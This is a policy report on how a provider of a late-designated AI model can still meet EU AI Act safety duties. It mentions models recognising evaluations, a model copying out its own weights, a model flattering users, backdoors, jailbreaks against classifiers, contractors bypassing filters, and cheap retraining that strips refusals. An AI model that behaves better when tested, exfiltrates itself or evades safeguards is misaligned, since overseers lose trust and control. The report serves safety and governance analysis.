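A model that has seen test questions in training may remember the answers. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam tested for this in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), using a popular benchmark of real software bugs. They gave models the written description of a bug but none of the code, and asked which file contained the bug. The best model named the right file up to 76% of the time for bugs in the benchmark, but at most 53% of the time for bugs from software projects outside it. Part of the gap may reflect familiarity with well-known projects, but either way the benchmark overstates how well a model would handle unfamiliar code.

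Late testing makes this problem worse only if the provider has kept training the model. The original version of Model M, with its March 2026 weights, can't have been trained on a question written in December 2026, so the newest tests are the least likely to be contaminated. A version with further training may have been trained on tests published in the meantime. Some test designers put a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can filter them out of training data. A provider that ignored these strings has made its own later testing harder.

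Learning a test in advance can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on the test. A model that has memorised answers to a test of hacking skills looks more dangerous, which is at least a cautious mistake, while one that has learned the prompts in a refusal test looks safer. For refusals especially, the provider should write new questions and keep them private. It can still check that private questions are fair by having people try them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) mentions that two people tried the private tasks of the first ARC-AGI benchmark and scored 97% and 98%.

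AI models can often recognise a test when asked. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. This does not show that models notice tests unprompted and behave better as a result, but evaluators already worry that they might. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deception, raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates.

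A model tested after release may be better at recognising evaluations if further training on recent text has taught it what they look like. But its provider can compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real conversations, which isn't possible before release. If the model is noticeably more careful in tests, this shows that it can tell them apart from real use.

### The "similarly safe or safer model" rule

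The Code exempts some providers from part of this work. If a model poses no more of a given systemic risk than another model that counts as safe, its provider doesn't need external evaluators for that risk and doesn't have to offer them free access after release. If the same holds for every systemic risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates to the Model Report. It still has to identify the risks and run up-to-date benchmarks itself. In a talk titled *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos calls this a "pretty broad ranging clause" and counts it among the provisions that keep the Code focused on the frontier.

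The model used for comparison, called the "safe reference model", must either have gone through the Code's full assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025. The provider also needs detailed knowledge of the model, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. An older model can therefore serve as the standard of safety even if nobody has assessed it under the Code. The drafters may have reasoned that such models had been in public use for some time without a catastrophe, but that is weak evidence about rare and severe harms.

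Model M came out in March 2026, too late for this treatment, so it can't be a reference model until it has completed a full assessment. It could still qualify as similarly safe or safer when compared with a reference model. Its provider must not foresee any materially different way the risk could arise, or know of any difference between the two models, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. Model M's benchmark scores must also be no higher than the reference model's, apart from small differences that don't matter for the risk.

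An older model from the same company will rarely work as a comparison, because Model M was designated for being unusually capable. A competitor's model is also difficult to use, because the provider would need all the information required to assess it fully, and even models with downloadable weights seldom come with that. The best prospect is a stronger successor from the same company. Once the company has taken that successor through the full process, Model M may qualify for some relief if it scores lower on everything and its safeguards are not noticeably worse.

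Comparing scores is harder than the rule suggests because the ranking can depend on the test setup. GPT-5.6 Sol scored far below Opus 5 under ARC-AGI-3's official setup but above it under OpenAI's. ARC-AGI-3 does not test dangerous abilities, but the same reversal could happen on a test that does. A provider that relies on this rule should compare the two models with each running in the harness where it performs best.

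A reference model can also lose its status if someone finds a harness that makes it far more capable, or if it is involved in a serious incident. The provider then has six months to find another reference model or complete every part of the assessment it skipped. If Model M's reference model lost its status on 1 March 2027, the provider would have until 1 September to replace it or finish the missing work, including the external evaluation.

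## Which safety mitigations can still be added, and which needed different training?

Suppose the tests of early 2027 show that Model M gives a novice real help with a biological weapon. Article 55(1)(b) requires its provider to mitigate systemic risks as well as assess them, so the provider has to act on that result. It can add checks around the model within weeks, but it can no longer choose the pre-training data that the knowledge came from.

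### What Article 55(1)(b) requires

The relevant paragraph of the EU AI Act names no particular mitigation. The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, requires safeguards to be appropriate and to ensure that the risks are acceptable. Of the eight example safeguards in Measure 5.1, only the first, filtering and cleaning the training data, clearly belongs to the training stage. Most of the others, such as filtering the model's answers or limiting who can use it, work on a finished model. The Code's recitals also support alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. A provider that never filtered its training data can therefore make up for that with a later measure of equal effect.

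A critic could object that Article 55(1)(b) covers systemic risks "including their sources", and that it includes risks that stem from a model's development. If the source of the biological risk is knowledge stored in the weights, a filter in front of the model does not remove that source. The critic could add that, under the Code's recitals, appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, report that most leading AI companies already do some basic filtering of training data.

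The outcome-based reading still seems better. A provider can assess the source of a risk and mitigate the resulting risk without removing the source. The European Commission's text of recital 114 gives examples of what providers should do, including risk-management policies and monitoring after release, and none is a training method. The critic's reading would also put the provider of almost every late-designated model in permanent breach, however safe it had made the model.

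The provider still has to show that the later measure is as good. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be robust enough under attack, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". This qualification helps Model M a great deal, because a weak safeguard that someone could train out of a downloaded model in an afternoon may hold well on a model that runs only on its provider's servers.

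### Access limits and user vetting

The provider controls who uses Model M and for what. Without changing the weights, it can check customers' identities, reserve the riskiest functions for vetted laboratories, and cap the number of requests. A company with customer accounts can impose the first limits within a day, though proper vetting takes staff and a written procedure. The main drawback is commercial, since some customers will leave and others may have contracts that guarantee them access.

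The Code describes staged access as starting with a small group and widening as monitoring results come in. A provider that adds it after release has to cut access from everyone to a vetted group, but it can end up with the same users.

Vetting works best where few people have a legitimate need for the model's help, as in advanced virology. It does little against mass manipulation, because the harmful requests look like ordinary writing jobs and almost any customer could make them. It also fails when somebody steals or resells a vetted account. The provider can still do all of this vetting for Model M, so the grade is *met in full*.

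### Filters on inputs and outputs

A filter is usually a separate, smaller AI model. It checks users' messages and the main model's answers, and it stops the exchange if it detects something dangerous. Adding a filter doesn't change the main model, so a provider can do it at any time.

Anthropic has published results on two generations of such filters. To train one, it writes a "constitution", plain-language rules about which content is allowed (college chemistry, for instance) and which isn't (making chemical weapons). It then has AI models generate example conversations from the rules and trains the filter on them. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that attempts to get past the model's safeguards succeeded 86% of the time without filters and 4.4% of the time with the first generation.

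According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), those filters increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, they also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

The second generation, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues present in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), needs much less computation. A very light check uses the main model's internal activity to screen every conversation. Only suspicious conversations go on to a stronger filter, which checks both the user's messages and the model's replies. The system adds roughly 1% to the computation required and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. On a service with a million harmless queries a day, that is 500 wrong refusals, compared with about 3,800 for the first generation.

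Anthropic tested these systems by asking people to find a "universal jailbreak", a single strategy that reliably gets detailed answers to dangerous questions. The testers had eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts on a first-generation system. They found one such attack and no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on the newest system, over more than 1,700 hours of testing.

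One discovery is too little evidence to estimate a failure rate reliably. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. A provider should therefore expect a determined group to bypass the safeguards eventually. Attacks of this kind often make the model's answers worse, however, so the group may gain less from them. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under another.

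A provider can build a filter after releasing the model it protects. Anthropic built one of the intermediate versions of its filter from Claude Haiku 4.5 and used it to guard Claude Opus 4, which had come out about five months earlier. Model M's provider would probably need a few weeks for a rough filter and some months for a good one. Testing takes up much of that time, since 1,700 hours is about a month of full-time work for ten people. But the provider already has live traffic, so it can run the filter silently on real conversations and count the refusals it would have gotten wrong before letting it block anything.

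Anthropic's figures cover only questions about weapons. Filtering is likely to be harder for cyberattacks, because network defenders ask for much the same code as attackers. Even so, a filter added in 2027 should protect Model M about as well as one added in March 2026 would have, and probably better, because the methods have improved quickly. The grade is *met in full*.

### Further training to refuse

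A provider can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. The provider collects examples of such requests, pairs each with a refusal, and adjusts the weights until the model refuses similar requests.

Training Model M on 100 million tokens of such examples would take only about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the approximation used earlier, or 1/150,000 of its pre-training compute. Most of the effort goes into writing good examples and checking afterwards that the model hasn't begun to refuse harmless questions.

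Refusal training resists attacks less well than a good filter. In Anthropic's test, the Claude model without filters gave way to 86% of attacks, so its built-in safety training stopped only about one in seven. That is a harsh measure, since people devise such attacks to defeat this training. Further training also removes refusals easily. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) concludes from earlier research that a few hundred training steps or fewer consistently undo existing safeguards of this type. For a closed model like Model M, that matters mainly if the provider sells a fine-tuning service.

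Rathi and Radford tested whether refusal training works worse on a model whose provider never filtered its data. They used models of 1.8 billion parameters, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and trained each model to refuse health questions and answer everything else normally. Models trained on data with the medical words removed refused health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. But when the researchers removed whole documents instead, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. An unfiltered model like Model M therefore misses a possible benefit of removing individual words, but avoids the excess refusals that came with removing whole documents.

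For some risks, the missing filter may not matter. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as facts about pathogens, from tendencies, such as producing toxic text or going along with harmful requests. They cite two studies in which models trained without harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. If so, later training is the right way to address tendencies, and Model M's provider has lost little by not filtering. The grade for refusal training is *met in full*.

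### Unlearning

"Unlearning" is meant to remove information from a model, whereas refusal training teaches the model to withhold it. The provider assembles a "forget set" of texts on the dangerous subject and changes the weights so that the model becomes bad at producing them, while trying to preserve its behaviour on a "retain set" of ordinary text. The Code doesn't name unlearning, but its last example covers "other emerging safety mitigations".

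McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, show how little computing power this can take. They made eight calculated changes to the weights of a finished 7-billion-parameter model, using a single graphics chip. They measured the effect with WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge about weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. The model's score fell from 64.3% to 30.1% on the biology questions and from 44.7% to 27.7% on the cybersecurity questions. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only about one point.

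The researchers then trained the model for another 200 steps, and nearly all of the biology score came back. With two older methods, even training on Wikipedia articles restored it. The new method resisted Wikipedia training better, but training on ordinary biology papers undid it. This suggests that unlearning mostly hides knowledge and leaves much of it in the weights.

Later work offers explanations for this. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that unlearning mainly changes the dominant patterns in a model's internal activity, which further training easily restores. It proposes a method that works on the weaker patterns and reports substantially less recovery on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity sets. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) explains the problem by what the methods optimise. They make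 unwanted answers improbable for the current model but don't control how quickly new training can make those answers probable again.

Better results on an ordinary test of forgetting don't guarantee that the forgetting will last, either. *BLADE* (2026) compares its new method with seven others on facts about invented authors. In one test, the new method scored 0.97 on a combined measure of forgetting the right facts and keeping the rest, and the next best method scored 0.83. Both did worse after a single round of retraining on the forgotten facts.

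The provider of a closed model can suppress the knowledge again by adding the original change back to the weights whenever it updates the model or a customer fine-tunes it. McKinney and colleagues found that doing this after the further training suppressed the biology score again, even in a model that had trained directly on the forgotten texts. For users who can only send prompts, the knowledge stays suppressed as long as the provider keeps reapplying the change and no jailbreak brings the knowledge out.

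However, the unlearned model produced gibberish in response to some texts about virology, genetics or hacking, and another method damaged the model's ability to write simple programs. Model M's legitimate customers in medicine and computer security would notice such side effects. The provider could vet these customers and offer them the original version, but this would keep the dangerous knowledge available to them.

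Unlearning gets the grade *met in part* because the provider can suppress the knowledge cheaply and within days or weeks, but nobody has yet shown a reliable way to remove it.

### Filtering the pre-training data

The most durable protection is to keep text that teaches dangerous subjects out of the training data. Before pre-training, the provider runs the data through a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) and removes that text.

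O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of words linked to biological threats, which removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. A two-stage version sent those documents to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but far worse on questions about biological threats.

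The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained resistant throughout, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Training on Wikipedia articles restored none of the knowledge.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is still not much. The whole procedure took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, and anyone who can run it can run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle would be getting good training text. Even the WMDP texts and questions, which are fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to make.

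Two smaller comparisons also favour filtering over unlearning. Rathi and Radford measured how much retraining each kind of model needed to match an unfiltered one on medical text. The 1.8-billion-parameter unlearned model needed a thirteenth as many tokens as the model trained without medical words, and two-thirds as many as the model trained without medical documents. The gap grew with model size. If that trend continues to 70 billion parameters, Model M is at a greater disadvantage than these small experiments suggest.

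*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Jones and Anil, 2025) describes a way to confine unwanted knowledge to a set part of the weights during training, so that a developer can delete that part afterwards. Restoring the knowledge then took seven times as many steps as it did after ordinary unlearning. A provider that had trained Model M this way could remove its biological knowledge today. Like filtering, the method must be chosen before training starts.

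Filtering pretraining data can have only a small effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models at Anthropic, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered the score on questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%, with no significant loss on harmless subjects. This removed a third of the score above chance. Stricter filters lower the score further, but they also remove more ordinary science from the data.

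It is hard to tell how common serious filtering is. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, calls the large companies "incredibly secretive" about their pre-training. OpenAI, however, disclosed that it filtered hazardous biological material out of the data for a model with public weights. Model M's provider may also have done some filtering, perhaps for quality or to remove toxic text, and should check its records before concluding that it did none.

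If the provider did no filtering, the only complete remedy is to train the model again. Suppose one graphics chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. Repeating Model M's pre-training would then take about 4.4 million chip-hours, which is 46 days on 4,000 chips and roughly $9 million at $2 an hour. The provider would also have to repeat the later training and the tests. Filtering before the first run would probably have added less than 1% to the cost.

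Repeating pre-training on filtered data would not fix Model M, because the result would count as a different model. The provider could move its customers to the new model and retire Model M, which may be the best choice if it was going to train a new model anyway. For Model M itself, filtering the pre-training data is *no longer met*.

### Cases where no later measure is equal

The law lets a provider replace the missing filter only with something equally effective, and whether anything is equally effective depends on the threat.

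Model M's customers can connect it to search tools, and in that setting a safeguard added after training works better than filtering the training data. This safeguard, called "circuit breaking", disrupts the model's internal processing whenever a dangerous subject comes up. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models biology questions together with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models had not learned the material in training, but they answered well because they could use the passage. The models with circuit breaking did not answer well. Model M's provider can add circuit breaking now, but further training quickly removes its effect, as it does with unlearning.

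Against a user who can only type prompts and has no search tool, filters, refusals and suppressed knowledge may together work almost as well as data filtering would have. But a jailbreak that defeats all of them gives access to knowledge that a model trained on filtered data would mostly lack. O'Brien and colleagues consider data filtering relevant to closed models for this reason. The difference matters most where a single successful jailbreak could be catastrophic.

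If somebody steals the weights or the provider publishes them, measures added later lose most of their value. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the external filters and train away the refusals and the unlearning. Much protection remains only against uses that require something the model never learned, and no measure added in 2027 can replace that. The provider can reduce the chance of theft, but that is a security measure rather than a safety mitigation.

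The answer is least clear for risks that come from the model's own conduct, such as deceiving its developers. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI system could scheme or sabotage from the pre-training data, but they leave this idea to future work and did not test it. A provider that starts late can still train against such behaviour and monitor for it, but nobody can tell whether these steps work as well as filtering the data, because the benefit of filtering has not been measured.

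Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a provider judging whether a risk is acceptable to leave a safety margin that allows for people circumventing its safeguards. A provider whose model has dangerous knowledge in its weights should assume that the safeguards around the model will sometimes fail, so it needs a wider margin. It might offer biology functions only to vetted users, whereas the provider of a model trained on filtered data could have offered them to everyone.

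### If the risk stays unacceptable

Measure 4.2 applies when the provider cannot call the risks acceptable, or can foresee that it soon won't be able to. Besides adding safeguards and repeating the assessment, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". The Code sets no fixed order among the three. Restricting can mean a change to the licence or to the permitted uses. Withdrawal generally means that the provider stops supplying the model, and recall that it also takes back or disables what customers already have. With Model M, which runs on the provider's own servers, switching off the interface does both at once. If a cloud company hosts a copy, the provider has to have that copy disabled as well. (The Commission can also order these steps, which is a separate matter.)

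The provider of a closed model can always reduce the remaining risk from its service to an acceptable level, if necessary by ending the service. The duty in Article 55(1)(b) as a whole is therefore graded *met in full* for the period from designation onwards.

A provider can quickly reverse a change to a closed model, as OpenAI did in 2025. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI says it changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the problem, then began a return to the previous version on 28 April that took about a day. The duties on general-purpose AI models did not yet apply, so OpenAI acted voluntarily.

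The rollback worked because an update had introduced the fault and OpenAI still had the previous version. Model M's provider could do the same if a round of further training had made the model more dangerous. But if the dangerous knowledge dates from pre-training, every version of Model M has it, so a rollback would not remove it. The provider would then have to restrict or withdraw the model until the new safeguards were ready.

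## Can the model's weights still be secured, and what remains possible once they are public?

Most of the safeguards that Model M's provider can add in 2027 work only while it controls the weights. Article 55(1)(d) requires the provider to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The provider can still do this if it has kept the weights secret, although some of the work takes months. Once it has published them, it has little left to protect and also loses much of its ability to mitigate the model's risks.

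### What the Code requires

Under Commitment 6 of the Code, by Samwald and colleagues, the provider first writes a Security Goal, which names the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders. In the Code, the outsiders are about as capable as ten experienced security professionals and spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. Insiders include disgruntled employees, industrial spies and the model itself, if it tries to copy its own weights out.

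The provider must add any other attackers it should expect, given the model's current and possible future capabilities. For a model that gives real help with biological weapons, these arguably include governments.

Appendix 4 lists the security measures. The main ones for the weights are:

- a register of every device and location that holds a copy
- encryption of copies in storage and in transit, with decryption only into temporary memory
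- access only for the people and software that need it, with a check at least every six months
- background checks on employees and contractors who could get at the weights
- limits on how much data can leave through any interface connected to the weights
- security reviews by outsiders, simulated attacks and rewards for people who report flaws

The appendix protects "unreleased model parameters". It applies to Model M, even though the model is already on the market, because the provider released only access to the model and kept the parameters.

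A provider may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It needs regular outside reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate, but a company that has just acquired these duties would struggle to show that its expertise is adequate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues more broadly for rigorous outside assessment of security at leading AI companies.

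### What the provider can do at once, and what takes months

The times below are rough estimates for a company that already has a competent security team.

| Time needed | Measures |
|---|---|
| Days | Closing unnecessary accounts, multi-factor authentication, alerts when someone copies the weights, a cap on outgoing data |
| Weeks | A full register of copies, encryption of all stored copies, background checks, staff training |
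| Months | Specialised chips, changes to the data centre, a thorough outside review and the repairs that follow |

Many developers will have existing policies or practices to build on. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security among the elements shared by 12 companies' policies. RAND, an American research institute, says the measures at its lower security levels are close to practices that most frontier developers may already follow.

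The specialised chips support "confidential computing", which protects a model's weights during use and can prove which software is running. Without it, the weights normally sit unencrypted in the machine's memory, where an intruder with enough control could read them. If Model M runs on chips that lack this feature, the provider has to move the service to other machines. A company that rents its chips might do that in weeks, while one that owns them may have to order new ones and refit part of its data centre.

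A cap on outgoing data is a useful stopgap. An intruder could send Model M's 140 gigabytes of weights over a 1-gigabit connection in about 19 minutes. If the provider limits the connection to 1 megabit a second, the same theft takes 13 days, which gives security staff a fair chance of noticing it. The limited connection can still carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second, so users might not notice the limit.

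The Code allows a provider to introduce security measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. This does little to help a late provider, because Model M already has the capabilities that led to its designation. The provider should tell the AI Office which measures are still missing, when they will be ready and what it is doing in the meantime.

### How secure the leading companies are

The usual measure of weight security is a five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues that the Code cites. A summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, mentions 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. At level 3, a company can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. At level 4, it can probably stop most standard operations by leading state-level hackers, and at level 5 it might stop most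 of their top-priority operations too.

Level 3 is close to the minimum Security Goal in the Code, since both address threats from insiders and well-equipped criminals. Even the market leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, may not have reached level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report of 4 December in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below that level. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* also places frontier companies at roughly level 3.

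Anthropic objects that RAND made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems, which is a good reason to doubt the exact level. But as Faisal points out, Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 risk report that its safeguards don't cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel methods. Anthropic believes no other leading developer is secure enough either. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had likewise designed its security measures to protect the weights against non-state attackers.

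Model M's provider could argue that "adequate" can't mean protection from governments if no company has achieved it. The AI Office could answer that the whole industry is inadequate, and nothing in the Act rules that out. Level 3 seems a realistic first-year aim for a company that starts in January 2027. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic's published plan to improve security covers roughly a year, and Anthropic began from a stronger position than a late provider probably will.

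Protecting the weights well doesn't stop every kind of unauthorised access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which they could reach for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors didn't need the weights, so Model M's provider should include vendors' accounts in its first round of checks.

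### What later security measures can't repair

**Stolen weights.** If the provider discovers in 2027 that somebody copied the weights in 2026, it can fix the security flaw and report the breach, but it can't get the copy back. Unless the copy was encrypted and the thief has no key, the provider has to assume that someone can run Model M without any safeguards, and repeat its risk assessment on that assumption.

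If the provider starts a register of copies of the weights in January 2027, it can list only the copies it finds. In the ten months since release, engineers may have left others on test servers, contractors' machines or personal disks. The provider can search its own devices for very large files and check cloud bills and access logs, but logs from spring 2026 may no longer exist. It can't prove that the register is complete. The provider should say so in the Model Report and allow for missing copies in the safety margin.

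**Training data.** Someone who slips text into the training data may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. The Code requires the provider to check the data for signs of tampering. Model M's 15 trillion tokens take up about 60 terabytes at four bytes each, so the provider could afford to store them. A provider that kept the data can still run the check after release.

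If the provider no longer has the training data, downloading it again isn't enough, because web pages change. The provider would need digital fingerprints of the original files to show that the new ones are identical. Without them, it can only test the model for strange behaviour, and testers who don't know what triggers that behaviour may never see it. For a provider with neither the data nor the fingerprints, the check on training data is *no longer met*.

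A competitor can extract a model's abilities by training its own model on the first model's answers, a process called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to US agencies, six firms based in China have done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Model M's provider can block suspicious accounts and limit future requests, but neither these measures nor securing the weights prevents a competitor from using answers it has already collected.

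The overall grade for Article 55(1)(d) is *met in full* if no copy has left the provider's control, because the provider can still secure every copy adequately. If a copy has left, the grade is *met in part*, because the provider can still protect its infrastructure and the versions that nobody stole.

### When the security commitment ends

Commitment 6 ends when the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one downloadable model, presumably because a thief could download the more capable model instead.

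Model M probably doesn't qualify in January 2027, since the Commission has just designated it for its unusual capabilities. But CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) cites researchers who say China's embrace of downloadable models is narrowing the gap with the United States. If one of these models overtakes Model M in the summer, the provider could be free of the commitment before its new chips arrive.

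The Code doesn't explain what makes one model "inferior" to another, which is a weakness in the exemption. Model M might be worse than an open model at most things but better at virology, in which case its theft would add a real danger. A cautious provider would compare the two on each systemic risk separately. It also has to compare individual versions, because a version with extra training in cyberattacks may need protection even if the ordinary version doesn't.

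Article 55(1)(d) itself contains no exemption for weaker models. The provider can argue that little protection is adequate for weights of little use to a thief, but the Act still covers the infrastructure the model runs on.

### Why publication is so hard to undo

Suppose instead that the provider published Model M's weights in March 2026 under an open-source licence. The provider may also sell access through its own service, but it cannot control what people do with their own copies.

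| Measure | On the provider's own service | On copies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Work | Work only if the person running the copy installs them |
| User vetting and request limits | Work | Have no effect |
| Refusal training and unlearning | Work | Reach only those who switch to the new version |
| Withdrawal | Ends the service | Stops new official downloads |
| New licence terms | Apply to customers who accept them | Rarely bind people who already have a copy |

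Nobody knows how many copies of such a model exist. A hosting site can count downloads from its own pages, but not the copies that people pass on afterwards, and one download by a large company may turn into hundreds of running copies. Copying is easy because users often compress models to half a byte per parameter, which would reduce Model M to about 35 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary USB stick. After ten months, deleting the official file would make the model slightly harder to find.

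Changing the licence doesn't work either, because a standard open-source licence continues to apply to copies already released under it. The European Commission also understands "open-source" to mean that people may pass the model on, even under their own terms, so someone who gets the March 2026 version from another user in 2028 may never see the provider's new terms. A few licences allow the provider to end them, mostly for a breach, but a licence is unlikely to deter someone who plans a crime.

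Retraining undoes refusals and unlearning, often within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues used a much longer attack on their filtered models, with 300 million tokens, but even that would need only about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP on a model of Model M's size. At the speed and price assumed earlier for repeating the pre-training, this would take about 88 chip-hours and cost $175, though good data for the attack may cost far more.

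### What the provider of an open model can still do

**Testing.** The provider can evaluate an open model as thoroughly as a closed one, so Article 55(1)(a) can be *met in full*. The tests must be harsher, because testers have to match the skills of people who can now retrain the model. Few developers seem to test this way. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation standards, and most met none.

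The provider has less trouble giving outside evaluators access. The Code accepts publication of the weights as one way to do it.

**Documentation and warnings.** The provider can document what the model can do, which safeguards are easy to remove and which uses it advises against. This documentation is compulsory once the model loses its open-source exemption. If the tests reveal a specific danger, the provider can also warn the people who defend against it, such as public health authorities or the makers of vulnerable software.

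The Code lists tools for other actors among its example safeguards. The provider could publish a filter that companies can run alongside the model, with instructions and test questions. Most businesses don't want to help someone build a weapon and may well install the filter, but it would not stop a user who wants the dangerous answers.

**Monitoring.** The provider has no logs from other people's machines, so it depends on users' reports and public sources. The Code suggests watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media for patterns of use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that watermarks and techniques for identifying models can help researchers trace outputs and study how models spread, if developers apply them consistently. A late provider can add such marks to new versions, but not to copies that people already have. (Reporting the incidents it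 hears about is a separate duty.)

Under the Code, monitoring lasts until the model's retirement "from being made available on the market". A provider could therefore delete the official download and claim that its monitoring duty is over, although thousands of people may still be using the model. The better reading is that monitoring continues for as long as anyone supplies the model in the EU. The Commission counts use as part of the model's lifecycle, which supports this reading.

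The provider can keep later versions on its own servers, release them to vetted users first, or remove dangerous material from the training data before the next pre-training run. It can also write safety restrictions into the licence for a new version. The Commission accepts such restrictions even in an open-source licence if they are proportionate, and a provider that has already lost the open-source exemption has less reason to avoid stricter ones.

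These steps reduce some of the risk, so Article 55(1)(b) is *met in part*. The provider's difficulty is greatest if the assessment finds the remaining risk unacceptable. With a closed model, it could end the service, but once the weights are public, it may do everything it can and barely reduce the risk.

Secrecy is *no longer met* for the published weights. A signatory doesn't breach Commitment 6 by failing to protect them, since the commitment ended on publication. The Act should be read the same way, because it allows companies to publish models with systemic risk. The provider should still sign the official files so that nobody can replace them with a backdoored version, and it should protect any versions it hasn't published.

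### When someone who modifies the model becomes a provider

Other companies may retrain an open model and release the result. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical indicator, it asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

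For Model M, the one-third threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $2.9 million of computing at the same assumed price. The $175 attack uses less than a ten-thousandth of that. Someone can therefore remove Model M's safeguards and publish the result while staying far below the threshold.

The AI Office could still argue that removing the safeguards significantly changes the systemic risk, because the one-third figure is only indicative. But the Commission has said that few modifications currently meet its criterion, which suggests it doesn't intend to pursue every hobbyist who removes a model's refusals.

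This leaves the original provider with more to assess. The Commission holds those who make large modifications responsible because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such extensive changes will affect the risk. But a provider can easily foresee that someone will spend $175 on removing refusals, so its own risk assessment has to cover that.

A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training computation and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. This threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, a hundred times higher than the 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP that applies if it isn't.

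A company that becomes a provider in this way needs documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary only for its own modification. If the original model was classified as having systemic risk, the modified model is too, and the company must notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 obligations.

Late designation complicates this. Suppose a company retrained the open Model M with 3 × 10^24 FLOP in September 2026. The company became a provider, but Model M had not yet been classified as having systemic risk. The original training and the retraining together used 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the presumption threshold of 10^25. The Guidelines cover modifications of a model that "has been classified" as having systemic risk, so Model M's designation in January doesn't seem to extend to the earlier modification. The Commission would probably have to designate the modified model separately.

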